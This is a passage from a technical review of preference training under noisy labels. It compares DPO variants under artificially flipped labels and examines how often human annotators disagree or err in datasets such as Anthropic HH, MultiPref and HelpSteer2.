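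Win rates and ranking accuracy also measure different abilities. Xu and colleagues measured both after training Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 40%, DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 61.8% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing. But its win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, rose from 60.1% to 64.4%. A language model can evidently lose the ability to rank pairs and still write good responses.

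The 5-point falls in win rate on the 3B model are near the low end of the range that earlier work reported for language models. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler found that a 10-point rise in the flip rate could cut the win rate by 30%. In the same year, Liang and colleagues tested DPO on two models and three data sets, with GPT-4 as the judge. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate in their tests by as little as 4 points, for Mistral-7B on instruction-following pairs, and as much as 22 points, for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR.

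### Direct comparisons with DPO

Qu and colleagues compared several methods directly with DPO in July 2026. They trained Llama-2-7B for one pass on TL;DR and Anthropic HH with 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference labels flipped. They then used GPT-5.1 to compare each model's responses to 800 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the same flipped labels. They presented each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

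The paper's own method, PACMR-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight from a small network, which takes the pair's margin and the sum of its two scores as inputs. The network learns to choose weights that keep the language model's preferences stable when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. A simpler version replaces the network with the fixed formula σ(z). If training treats that weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, the pull is σ(z)σ(−z), the same as the sigmoid loss's.

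The table shows wins minus losses against DPO, in percentage points. Dr. DPO is a variant designed to withstand errors in the data distribution.

| Method | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMR-DPO | 48 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 61 | 24 |
| Fixed weight σ(z) | 44 | 53 | 37 | 45 | 49 | 20 |
| Dr. DPO | 44 | 52 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 24 |
| rDPO | 33 | 41 | 41 | 25 | 33 | 22 |
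| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |

The fixed weight achieved between three quarters and all of PACMR-DPO's lead, so a simple fading left tail may account for most of the benefit. The measures differ from those used on the 3B model, which may explain why these leads look far larger. A model whose responses are only slightly better can win on most prompts in a direct comparison, but the same small improvement may rarely change the result against a fixed reference response. Because the opponent was always a DPO model trained on flipped labels, the scores also don't measure how much flipping the labels hurt each method.

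rDPO beat DPO in all six settings and cDPO lost in all six, which may have as much to do with how far each method moves the model as with how it treats wrong labels. At 40% flips, the best margin for a unanimous pair is 0.41 under DPO and only 0.08 under cDPO, while rDPO sets no limit. All the models came from a single training seed, so luck could explain some of the smaller differences in the table.

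Hölder-DPO, whose pull also fades in the left tail, had higher win rates than DPO on two larger models. Fujisawa and colleagues trained both models on OASST1, a collection of multilingual conversations, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. With GPT-4 as the judge, Ministral-8B had a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO and 58.0% with DPO. For NeMo-12B, the rates were 64.7% and 60.2%. They report no results without flips for these two models, so Hölder-DPO might have had some of this lead even with unflipped labels.

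### Does the loss help, or the filtering?

ROPO combines a partly damped loss with filtering, which discards suspect pairs, and resampling, which replaces them with new ones. Liang and colleagues separated the three by adding them one at a time for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
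| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filtering and resampling | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

At 40% flips, the loss alone adds 3.7 points to DPO's win rate and filtering adds another 1.7, which suggests that filtering is not the most effective part, as they claim it is. Adding resampling then lowers the win rate slightly, though it raises it by 1.6 points when no labels are flipped. The first column is less reliable than the others because DPO's 90.6% is the published score of another team's model, Zephyr-7B-β. The same loss also did less well in Nishimori and colleagues' test on the 3B model, where its lead over DPO hardly changed between 0% and 40% flips.

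Filtering works only if flipped pairs have higher losses than correct ones. Liang and colleagues selected the fifth of the TL;DR pairs with the highest losses. About 60% of the selected pairs had flipped labels when the losses came from a model trained with ROPO, and 34% did when they came from a model trained with DPO. If the overall flip rate was 20%, a random selection would have contained 20% flipped pairs. Discarding ROPO's selection would then lower the flip rate in the remaining pairs to 10%, while discarding DPO's would lower it only to 16.5%. Discarding ROPO's selection would also remove a tenth of the correctly labeled pairs.

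Flipped pairs become harder to find as their number grows. With 20% flips on TL;DR, the network in Qu and colleagues' PACMR-DPO gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flips on Anthropic HH, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50. PACMR-DPO still beat DPO there, but its weights barely distinguished flipped pairs from correct ones, so that distinction can't have produced the gain.

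Fujisawa and colleagues report detecting flipped labels almost perfectly on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic HH in which GPT-4 rewrote the weak responses. Wrong labels are unusually easy to spot there because the two responses often come from very different sources. On a harder task, in which GPT2-large continued movie reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO estimated a flip rate of 24% at its standard setting of γ = 2, and 93% of the pairs it marked as flipped had been flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% but lowered that share to 83%.

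Hölder-DPO was also used to clean the original Anthropic HH labels. Ordinary DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full data. If this holds more widely, a fading loss could be more useful for finding bad labels than as the final training loss.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Most of these experiments flip labels uniformly at random. Xu and colleagues instead scored each pair using features such as the lengths of its responses, and flipped the label of every pair whose score exceeded a threshold. They adjusted this rule until it flipped the share of labels they wanted. The table gives Pythia-1B's accuracy on clean test pairs from Golden HH.

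| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| ROPO | 98.8% | 93.3% | 82.9% | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| FA-DPO | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

The accuracy of both DPO and ROPO stayed within 4 points of the share of correct labels. Unlike the image network's accuracy, theirs would have suffered from the wrong labels even if the models had memorized nothing. All the labels are wrong among pairs with the features that trigger a flip, so a model that learns the pattern perfectly will rank new pairs with those features wrongly. A fading left tail can't help where most labels are wrong. FA-DPO can, because it estimates a flip rate for each pair and reverses the label's effect on training when the estimate exceeds 50%.

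The test suits FA-DPO because the simulated flips come from the same kind of logistic model that it uses to estimate them. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by giving the estimator only the length features. The result also depends on training the estimator before the main training starts. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with this warm-up and between 77% and 85% without it. Annotator mistakes that depend on something other than length could be much harder to correct.

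Patterned flips also hurt generated text far more on this data set. With 10% flips, DPO's ranking accuracy was still 93.5%, but its win rate against the model before preference training fell from 87% to 34%. ROPO kept a win rate of 81% at that flip rate, although it ranked pairs no better than DPO. On UltraFeedback, DPO's ranking accuracy had collapsed while its win rate held up, so neither measure reliably predicts the other.

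### Could β explain the differences?

Most of these comparisons use the same β for every loss, which can make a loss look bad only because it needs a different value. Tang and colleagues avoided this by tuning β for each loss in their summarization experiments, where all six losses did about equally well on unflipped labels. They also tried two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps and evaluated the model every 2,000 steps.

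As training moved the model away from its starting point, its win rate first rose and then fell under every loss. The exponential loss had a slightly higher peak than the others, though Tang and colleagues say the difference may not be statistically significant. So its unlimited pull did no visible harm with ordinary labels and a well-chosen β. A poorly chosen β did a lot of harm. With the logistic loss, a β of 0.01 let the model drift far from its starting point and perform badly, while a β of 100 held it so close that it could hardly improve.

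Nishimori et al., Qu et al. and Fujisawa et al. all set β to 0.1 for every method in their language-model tests. The sigmoid loss's lead of 1.3 to 3 points without flips could therefore mean that 0.1 suits it better than it suits DPO. The additional lead under flips is harder to explain this way, but the best β may depend on the flip rate. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and might protect DPO from some of the wrong labels. Tuning β separately for each loss at each flip rate would show how much of the lead comes from the choice of β.

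None of the five studies that flipped labels trained a model with AdaBoost's exponential loss, so they don't repeat its comparison with LogitBoost's loss on a language model. The two losses might perform similarly in a single pass with a small β, because their gradients differ little while margins are well below 1 in size. With more passes, flipped pairs could reach large negative margins, where the exponential loss should do worse.

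### How realistic are the tests?

Experiments that flip labels uniformly at random probably overstate how well losses with a fading left tail handle real annotation noise. A random flip is as likely to hit an obvious pair as a close one, and on an obvious pair the margin under the wrong label soon becomes negative enough for such a loss to discount it. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators are more likely to make mistakes when two responses are similar. The margin on such a pair tends to stay near zero, where the sigmoid loss gives a wrong label its greatest weight.

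The judges are language models too, and their standards can differ from those behind the labels. In the 3B experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged only which response was more helpful, but Anthropic HH also contains comparisons for harmlessness, in which the better reply may be a refusal. Flipping one of those labels could teach the model to give replies that GPT-4o-mini rates as more helpful, which may be one reason the win rate fell so little. By contrast, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in their UltraFeedback tests, and GPT-4 had also supplied the original labels. A high win rate there may partly reflect how well the model has learned GPT-4's preferences.

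The original labels also contain errors, so the "no flips" condition isn't a clean baseline. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH are wrong. The estimate is rough, since it depends on γ, but if it is right, flipping 40% of the labels at random raises the share of wrong labels from 25% to 45%. A robust loss could then beat DPO even without added flips, because it handles the existing errors better. The sigmoid loss's early lead is as consistent with this explanation as with a badly chosen β.

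The movie-review task largely avoids hidden errors in the original labels, because a sentiment classifier provided both the labels and the final scores. Fujisawa and colleagues kept only pairs in which the classifier scored one response clearly higher. With 10,000 of these pairs, Hölder-DPO had a higher average score than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate tested from 10% to 40%. Hidden label errors can't explain that lead, although all five methods again used a β of 0.1.

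## How often do annotators disagree, and how much of it is error?

Researchers who flip labels deliberately know the error rate because they chose it. The error rate of real annotators is unknown, so studies usually report agreement, which is how often two people who judge the same pair of responses choose the same one.

Agreement between annotators varies widely with the material they judge. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to questions about the scientific literature, and a second expert with a similar background judged 400 of the same pairs. *TaP* (2025) tested agreement on automatically generated preference data, and *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with an outside group. Raters picked winners in a test of emotional intelligence in *AttuneBench* (2026) and compared messages about vaccines in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground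 Opinions* (2024).

| Study | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *SciArena* | two experts from related fields | 82% |
| *TaP* | annotators on 300 random pairs | nearly 80% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | in-house experts and outsiders, ties set aside | 77% |
| *AttuneBench* | three raters, no ties | 57.6% |
| *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging* | crowd workers, ties allowed | 57.3% |

Guessing between two responses would give 50%, and two of the three *AttuneBench* raters agreed with each other only 49.1% of the time.

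Agreement also depends on how the task is worded. In the vaccine study, it fell from 57.3% to 44.2% when annotators scored each message separately instead of comparing the two, and ties more than doubled. To allow for such differences, many studies report *kappa* (κ), which is 0 when people agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic HH and found a κ of 0.46, which they call moderate.

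### Why agreement does not measure error

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, 16% of their labels could be wrong, or none could be. In the first case, every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently misses it 16% of the time. Both are then right on 70.6% of pairs and both wrong on 2.6%, so they agree on about 73%. In the second case, the annotators make no mistakes but have different tastes. If people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, two annotators agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the split ones, which is again 73%.

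A third annotator doesn't help. When three people choose between two responses, either all three agree or exactly one of the three possible pairings matches. An average agreement of 73% therefore means that all three agree on about 60% of pairs, whatever the cause of the disagreement. The two explanations give different results only from the fourth vote on:

| Votes on a pair | Careless annotators | Divided annotators |
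|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 to 1 | 39% | 27% |
| 2 to 2 | 11% | 20% |

Few public data sets have several votes per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used four that do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many votes per pair of answers to open-ended questions, and on some pairs the annotators split almost evenly among all the options.

Even with a large number of votes, we can't tell from the votes alone whether annotators disagree because of error or because their tastes differ. If annotators guessed on 54% of pairs because those pairs were too hard, the votes would split exactly as they would if tastes were divided, but half of the labels on those pairs, or 27% of all labels, would be wrong.

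Some methods assume an answer to how much disagreement is error. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) contrasts two traditions. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model assumes one true label per item and estimates how reliable each annotator is, so a person with unusual taste looks unreliable. More recent work treats disagreement as information about how people differ. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines real disagreement more narrowly, as differences in grades that leave the order of the responses unchanged. For example, one annotator may grade two responses "good" and "normal" while another grades them "good" and "bad". This definition excludes cases where two careful readers rank the goldfish poems in opposite orders.

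### What divided annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two data sets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between the two scores in a pair serves as the preference. The published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues put them back.

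A pair counted as *diverging* if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Agreement, measured with a version of κ that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

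Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Underspecified prompt | asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other plays the part | 20% | 22% |
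| Response style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | two levels of detail on Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | whether to suggest physical discipline for a pet | 16% | 0% |
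| Refusals | Capabilities | whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | whether to help design a game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | two ways to reject the premise of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | a false statement in an answer about number theory | 14% | 24% |

MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals divided its annotators much more often. In both data sets, verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement. According to Zhang and colleagues, factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. Better instructions might remove some of these disagreements, though *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences stay ill-defined even under a structured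 annotation protocol.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. Their taxonomy supports this only in part, because it has no category for an annotator's slip. Its "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another miss. Nearly every pair of responses differs in length or format, so a reader can usually find a sensible reason for a split. If one response was longer and a hurried annotator clicked the wrong button, the result could look like a disagreement about verbosity. Assigning the categories also takes judgment. When three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new pairs from each data set, their κ for the full set of causes was just under 0.6.

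### How reward models score contested pairs

Reward models favored one response almost as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed which response was better. Zhang and colleagues trained models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each data set and tested them on 500 new pairs. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores on the 1-to-5 scale. The average gap between its predicted scores for the two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better response and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

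A second test measured how well a small gap identifies strongly contested pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. This does not necessarily contradict the theory that the logistic loss has its best margin near zero when people split evenly, because the theory assumes many votes on the pair itself, and these pairs were new to the models. Training on every vote instead of the majority label lowered the MultiPref model's confidence from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, but also from 66% to 58% on ties. A small gap may also be a poor sign of disagreement because it can equally mean that people agree on a tie.

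Models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response did better. One that predicts a mean and a variance scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it chose the preferred response as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did.

The language model that Zhang and colleagues tested as a judge on MultiPref also declared a winner about as often when annotators diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). Most of the experiments with flipped labels relied on language-model judges, so their win rates may partly reflect which side of a real disagreement the judge favors.

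### Asking the same person twice

Asking an annotator the same question again can separate stable differences in taste from random errors. If annotators disagree only because their tastes differ, each should repeat their first answer, but if they disagree because of random errors, they should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other.

In *SciArena*, experts who judged pairs again after at least two weeks repeated their first answer 94% of the time, while different experts agreed with each other 82% of the time. If the experts all had the same tastes and differed only through random slips, the two rates would be equal. Instability therefore accounts for roughly 6 of the 18 points of disagreement, or about a third, assuming that few experts remembered their earlier answers.

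| Discipline | Agreement between experts | Same expert, asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% |
| Natural science | 82% | 94% |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% |
| Humanities and social science | 78% | 96% |

Experts in the humanities agreed with each other the least and were the most consistent over time, as one would expect if they held firm but different views. Healthcare experts disagreed less, and most of their disagreement could come from individuals changing their own answers.

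Ordinary users were much less consistent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). They compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and chose the same side on 51, or 68%. Differences in taste between people can't explain the changes, because each person rejudged their own pairs. Some of the changes may not be reversals, though, because participants could also answer "about the same".

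*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons for such changes. It reports 44 cases in PRISM, a data set of ratings from people in many countries, in which one person gave the same response to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The paper attributes 25 of these to people who had no real opinion, such as an annotator who scored an identical greeting 10, 50 and 100. It classes another 14 as opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases looked like carelessness.

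These shares cover only inconsistent ratings and depend on the researchers' own reading of each case. They also can't be converted into a flip rate, because a person can use a 100-point scale erratically and still choose consistently between two responses. But they do suggest that many unstable labels are neither mistakes nor firm preferences, since a person with no opinion has no correct label to give.

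Asking annotators the same question again does not catch every bad label. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test, as will one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive". So will an expert who keeps making the same factual mistake. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) had GPT-4 label Anthropic HH pairs four times to find ambiguous ones, but this is no substitute for asking people again, because models can be consistent where people are not. In *TaP*, models agreed with each other over 90% of the time.

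### How many labels are wrong?

Expert review gives the most direct estimates of annotator error. In *SciArena*, three of the paper's authors checked a sample of public votes and could assess 133. They judged 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% defensible but open to dispute, and 9.0% wrong. Only one reviewer checked each vote, and the reviewers knew which answer the voter had chosen, which may have made them lenient. Because only 12 votes were judged wrong, the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

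The estimates for Anthropic HH are much higher. Yeh and colleagues let their three relabelers choose a response or answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The majority preferred the rejected response on 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad on another 25%. So when the majority preferred one response, it contradicted the original label at least a third of the time.

Some of those contradictions come from plain mistakes. In one, a user who has heard enough about board games asks for other ideas for a date. The chosen response offers to invent a custom game, and the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. But a majority of three can also contradict a label that was not a mistake. If people split evenly on half of all pairs and nobody erred, the majority would contradict a single earlier label on 25% of all pairs. The relabeling is therefore compatible with an error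 rate anywhere from almost zero to a quarter or more.

The relabelers also wrote down their reasons, and Yeh and colleagues used these notes to sort two groups of pairs:

| Source of trouble | Relabelers disagreed | Both responses bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabeling | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both responses | 0% | 39% |
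| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 4% | 36% |

The table shows that careful readers rarely disagree because of an obviously wrong label. The 2% is not an error rate for the whole data set, because the table leaves out the pairs on which the relabelers agreed. Three careful readers will usually agree that a label is plainly wrong, so most mistakes would be among those pairs.

It makes little sense to call a label correct or incorrect when both responses are bad. The original annotators had no way to reject both, so they had to choose between, for example, two sets of tips for robbing a neighbor's house.

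Fujisawa and colleagues used a different method to estimate the 25% for Anthropic HH. An extra scale factor in their loss estimates how much of the data the trained model fits, and the remainder is the estimated share of wrong labels. The match with the relabeling is weaker support than it looks, because the method cannot tell wrong labels from minority tastes and, at the same setting, greatly underestimated the true flip rate in the movie-review test. When they read the flagged pairs, they often found that both responses complied with a request the model should have refused, so many of the supposed mislabels may be pairs with no good choice.

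Cleaning experiments offer an indirect check, because reversing the labels that a method flags should improve the data if most of them are wrong. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested five ways of flagging suspect pairs on four data sets, and in each case compared removing the pairs with reversing their labels. They then trained Llama3-8B with DPO and scored its responses with a separate reward model. Removal scored higher than reversal in 16 of the 20 comparisons. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, they flagged pairs when most of six reward models disagreed with the label. The average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after reversal.

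The flagged pairs probably include many that are contested or in which both responses are bad, so neither label is much use. The comparison is not quite clean, because Yeh and Li trained the model to imitate the chosen responses before DPO, so reversing a label also changed which response the model imitated.

### Which pairs and which annotators?

Labels seem to be least reliable when the two responses are close, which a single flip rate cannot capture. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants stuck to 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The two groups had only 46 and 29 choices, so this difference could be chance, but *ReFigBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study. It compared an automated judge with 2,990 human choices between reconstructions of scientific figures. The judge and the human agreed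 about half the time when the judge's scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% when they were more than ten points apart. Some of the disagreement on close pairs must come from the judge's errors, though the judge still matched individual annotators more often than they matched each other.

This pattern is bad news for losses with a fading left tail, which barely discount wrong labels on close pairs.

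Errors also cluster by annotator. In a comparison of two chatbots, *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020) found that seven people cast all 54 votes for a clearly worse reply. Annotators differ in how often they declare ties. In the aesthetic comparisons in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator never declared a tie and another declared ties on 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

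Inconsistent annotators can shift the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This may be partly because erratic ratings average out near the middle of the scale, which lowers the scores of very harmful prompts. Screening out inconsistent annotators in advance would be difficult, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

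The evidence on length is mixed. Xu and colleagues included response length as an input to their flip-rate estimator because they assumed that long texts tire annotators, but they did not measure this. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators as a group favored longer responses, but in their own data individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. If every annotator wrongly favored the longer response, they would agree perfectly and repeat tests would find no inconsistency, so only a reviewer without that bias could detect the error.

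## Which loss suits which kind of disagreement?

Annotators make mistakes on easy pairs, and they disagree on pairs that have no right answer. A loss that handles mistakes well can handle disagreements badly, so the choice of loss depends on which is more common in the data.

### Three kinds of data

| Labels | What helps | What harms | Tested | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly random errors on clear pairs | a fading left tail with equal pulls at z and −z (sigmoid) | a left tail that keeps rising (exponential) | the sigmoid loss, on language models with flipped labels | the harm from the exponential loss, which comes from boosting and arithmetic |
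| Mostly contested pairs | a loss with a finite best margin (logistic, squared) | a loss that ignores the size of the majority (sigmoid, hinge) | vote shares against majority labels, with the logistic loss | the benefit to people in the minority |
| A mixture | a fading left tail and a finite best margin (the noise term) | the sigmoid loss on contested pairs, the logistic loss on slips | per-pair flip rates, on simulated errors | almost everything else |

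When nearly every pair has an obvious winner, the sigmoid loss lets the correct labels determine which response the model prefers. Its usual drawback is that it discards the size of the majority, but this matters little here because people hardly disagree.

On contested pairs, a strongly negative margin means that the model has become far surer than the annotators are. The logistic loss corrects this because it keeps a steady gradient on the minority labels, and a fading left tail removes that correction. Even the logistic loss doesn't move the model towards minority labels, though. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) split its test pairs by whether the chosen response matched the majority's view, and found that DPO raised the margins on majority pairs while those on minority pairs stayed negative and kept falling. Some of this is expected, since on a 60/40 pair the best logistic margin is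 0.41 for a majority label and −0.41 for a minority one. Only a minority margin well below −0.41 on such a pair would show that DPO had overstated the majority.

When labels mix sincere disagreement with mistakes, the noise term with a flip rate of 10% is a reasonable compromise. At the best margin of a 60/40 pair, a minority label has a pull of 0.46, compared with 0.60 under the logistic loss. At z = −5, the pull is 0.05, compared with 0.99. Sincere minority labels therefore keep most of their influence, while mistakes on clear pairs lose most of theirs. But the loss treats any minority of 10% or less as error and drives the margin to infinity, which is wrong if those labels are sincere. Like any loss with a fading left tail, it also does little about errors on close pairs.

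### Training on vote shares

If several people have judged a pair, the developer can train on their average loss, qφ(z) + (1 − q)φ(−z), where q is the share who preferred response A and z is A's score minus B's. This is the same as training on every vote separately and giving each pair equal total weight. The usual alternative is to keep only the majority's choice.

With the logistic loss, the net pull on the margin z is q − σ(z), where q is the share of votes for the majority's choice. For a 3–2 vote, the pull reaches zero at σ(z) = 0.6, a margin of 0.41. For a 5–0 vote, it is 1 − σ(z), which never reaches zero, so the loss has no finite minimum. The sigmoid loss has no finite minimum for either vote. It keeps pushing both margins up, though at any given margin it pulls five times as hard on the 5–0 pair.

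A divided population can easily produce five matching votes, so one remedy is to add an imaginary vote for each side. The 5–0 vote then counts as 6–1, with a best margin of 1.79, and the 3–2 vote counts as 4–3, with a best margin of 0.29. Five votes are also too few to identify the majority reliably. If people split 60/40, a panel of five backs the less popular response 32% of the time.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compared vote shares with majority labels for training Bradley-Terry reward models. On MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, where each pair has a designated better answer (75.9% against 71.7%). Vote shares gave higher accuracy on PPE-P, which consists of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%), and predicted probabilities closer to the outcomes (mean squared error of 0.236 against 0.295). Reinforcement learning with the majority-label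 reward model soon made a small language model's responses worse, as judged by a stronger reward model. The vote-share model was less prone to this.

With DPO the results point the other way. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) trained on vote shares by using cDPO's formula with each pair's own minority share as ε. It also tested a new method, GDPO, which multiplies the margin by 2q − 1 inside the logistic loss, so that an even split has no pull at all. These are the win rates against reference responses from two larger models, for everyday plans and for helpful replies:

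| Method | Plans, against PaLM 2-L | Plans, against GPT-4 | Replies, against PaLM 2-L | Replies, against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 83.2% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 16.2% |
| Logistic loss on vote shares | 76.0% | 35.7% | 83.3% | 16.1% |
| GDPO | 85.5% | 72.4% | 88.9% | 19.8% |

The vote-share loss produced the worst plans of the three losses, yet it was the best at predicting which response would win. The paper's explanation is that the loss fits the distribution of preferences, while the model, which generated text without randomness, had to produce one good answer.

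That explanation is plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence about human disagreement because no people voted. The "shares" were PaLM 2-L's probabilities for each answer, and the same model judged the results. A 70% probability from one model may reflect its doubt about which plan is better, even when a developer who knew the answer would want a firm preference. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several such substitutes for votes, including repeated queries to a language model and the outputs of a reward model. They cost less than human votes, but they measure a model's uncertainty rather than how many people would choose each response.

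### When does the size of a reward matter?

If a developer uses a reward model just to pick the best of several candidate responses, only the order of the rewards matters. Doubling or compressing the rewards doesn't change which response is picked, as long as their order stays the same.

When reinforcement learning penalizes a model for leaving the reference model, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales them. This multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). If β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, rewards fitted with the logistic loss lead the policy to write A instead of B as often as labelers preferred it, which is 60% of the time on a 60/40 pair and 95% on a 95/5 pair.

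If a different loss pushes the reward gap to 3 on both pairs, the model writes A 95% of the time on each. Raising β to 7.4 would bring the contested pair back to 60%, but it would also bring the clear pair down to 60%. Because β scales every gap by the same factor, it can't separate two gaps that the loss has made equal.

Even a correct vote share can be the wrong target, because votes don't record how much people care. Suppose 60% of people value A above B by 2 and the other 40% value B above A by 5. B's average value is higher by 0.8, but A wins 53% of the votes if each person votes according to the Bradley-Terry model. If everyone votes more noisily, which halves the value gaps in the model, A's share falls to 47% and B wins.

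*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same instability in DPO. When annotators differ, DPO ranks responses by their *Borda count* (here, how often each beats the alternatives) rather than by the average reward across users. In one of the paper's examples, doubling the noise in people's choices reverses the order of two responses. In another, DPO prefers medium-length summaries that no group strongly favors. Changing the tail of the loss wouldn't fix this, because the votes don't contain the necessary information.

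### Graded preferences and margins

Developers often ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to another, then discard the answers. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), annotators for Llama 3 chose among four strengths, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The developers merged the top two strengths and dropped all pairs with lower ratings.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to put grades into the logistic loss. The first requires the chosen response to win by a lead m, with the loss −log σ(z − m). The second multiplies the loss by a weight. The third converts the grade into a vote share. They have different effects on a wrong label, as the pulls show for typical settings:

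| Method | Strongest grade: z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 3 | Weakest grade: z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 3 or 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
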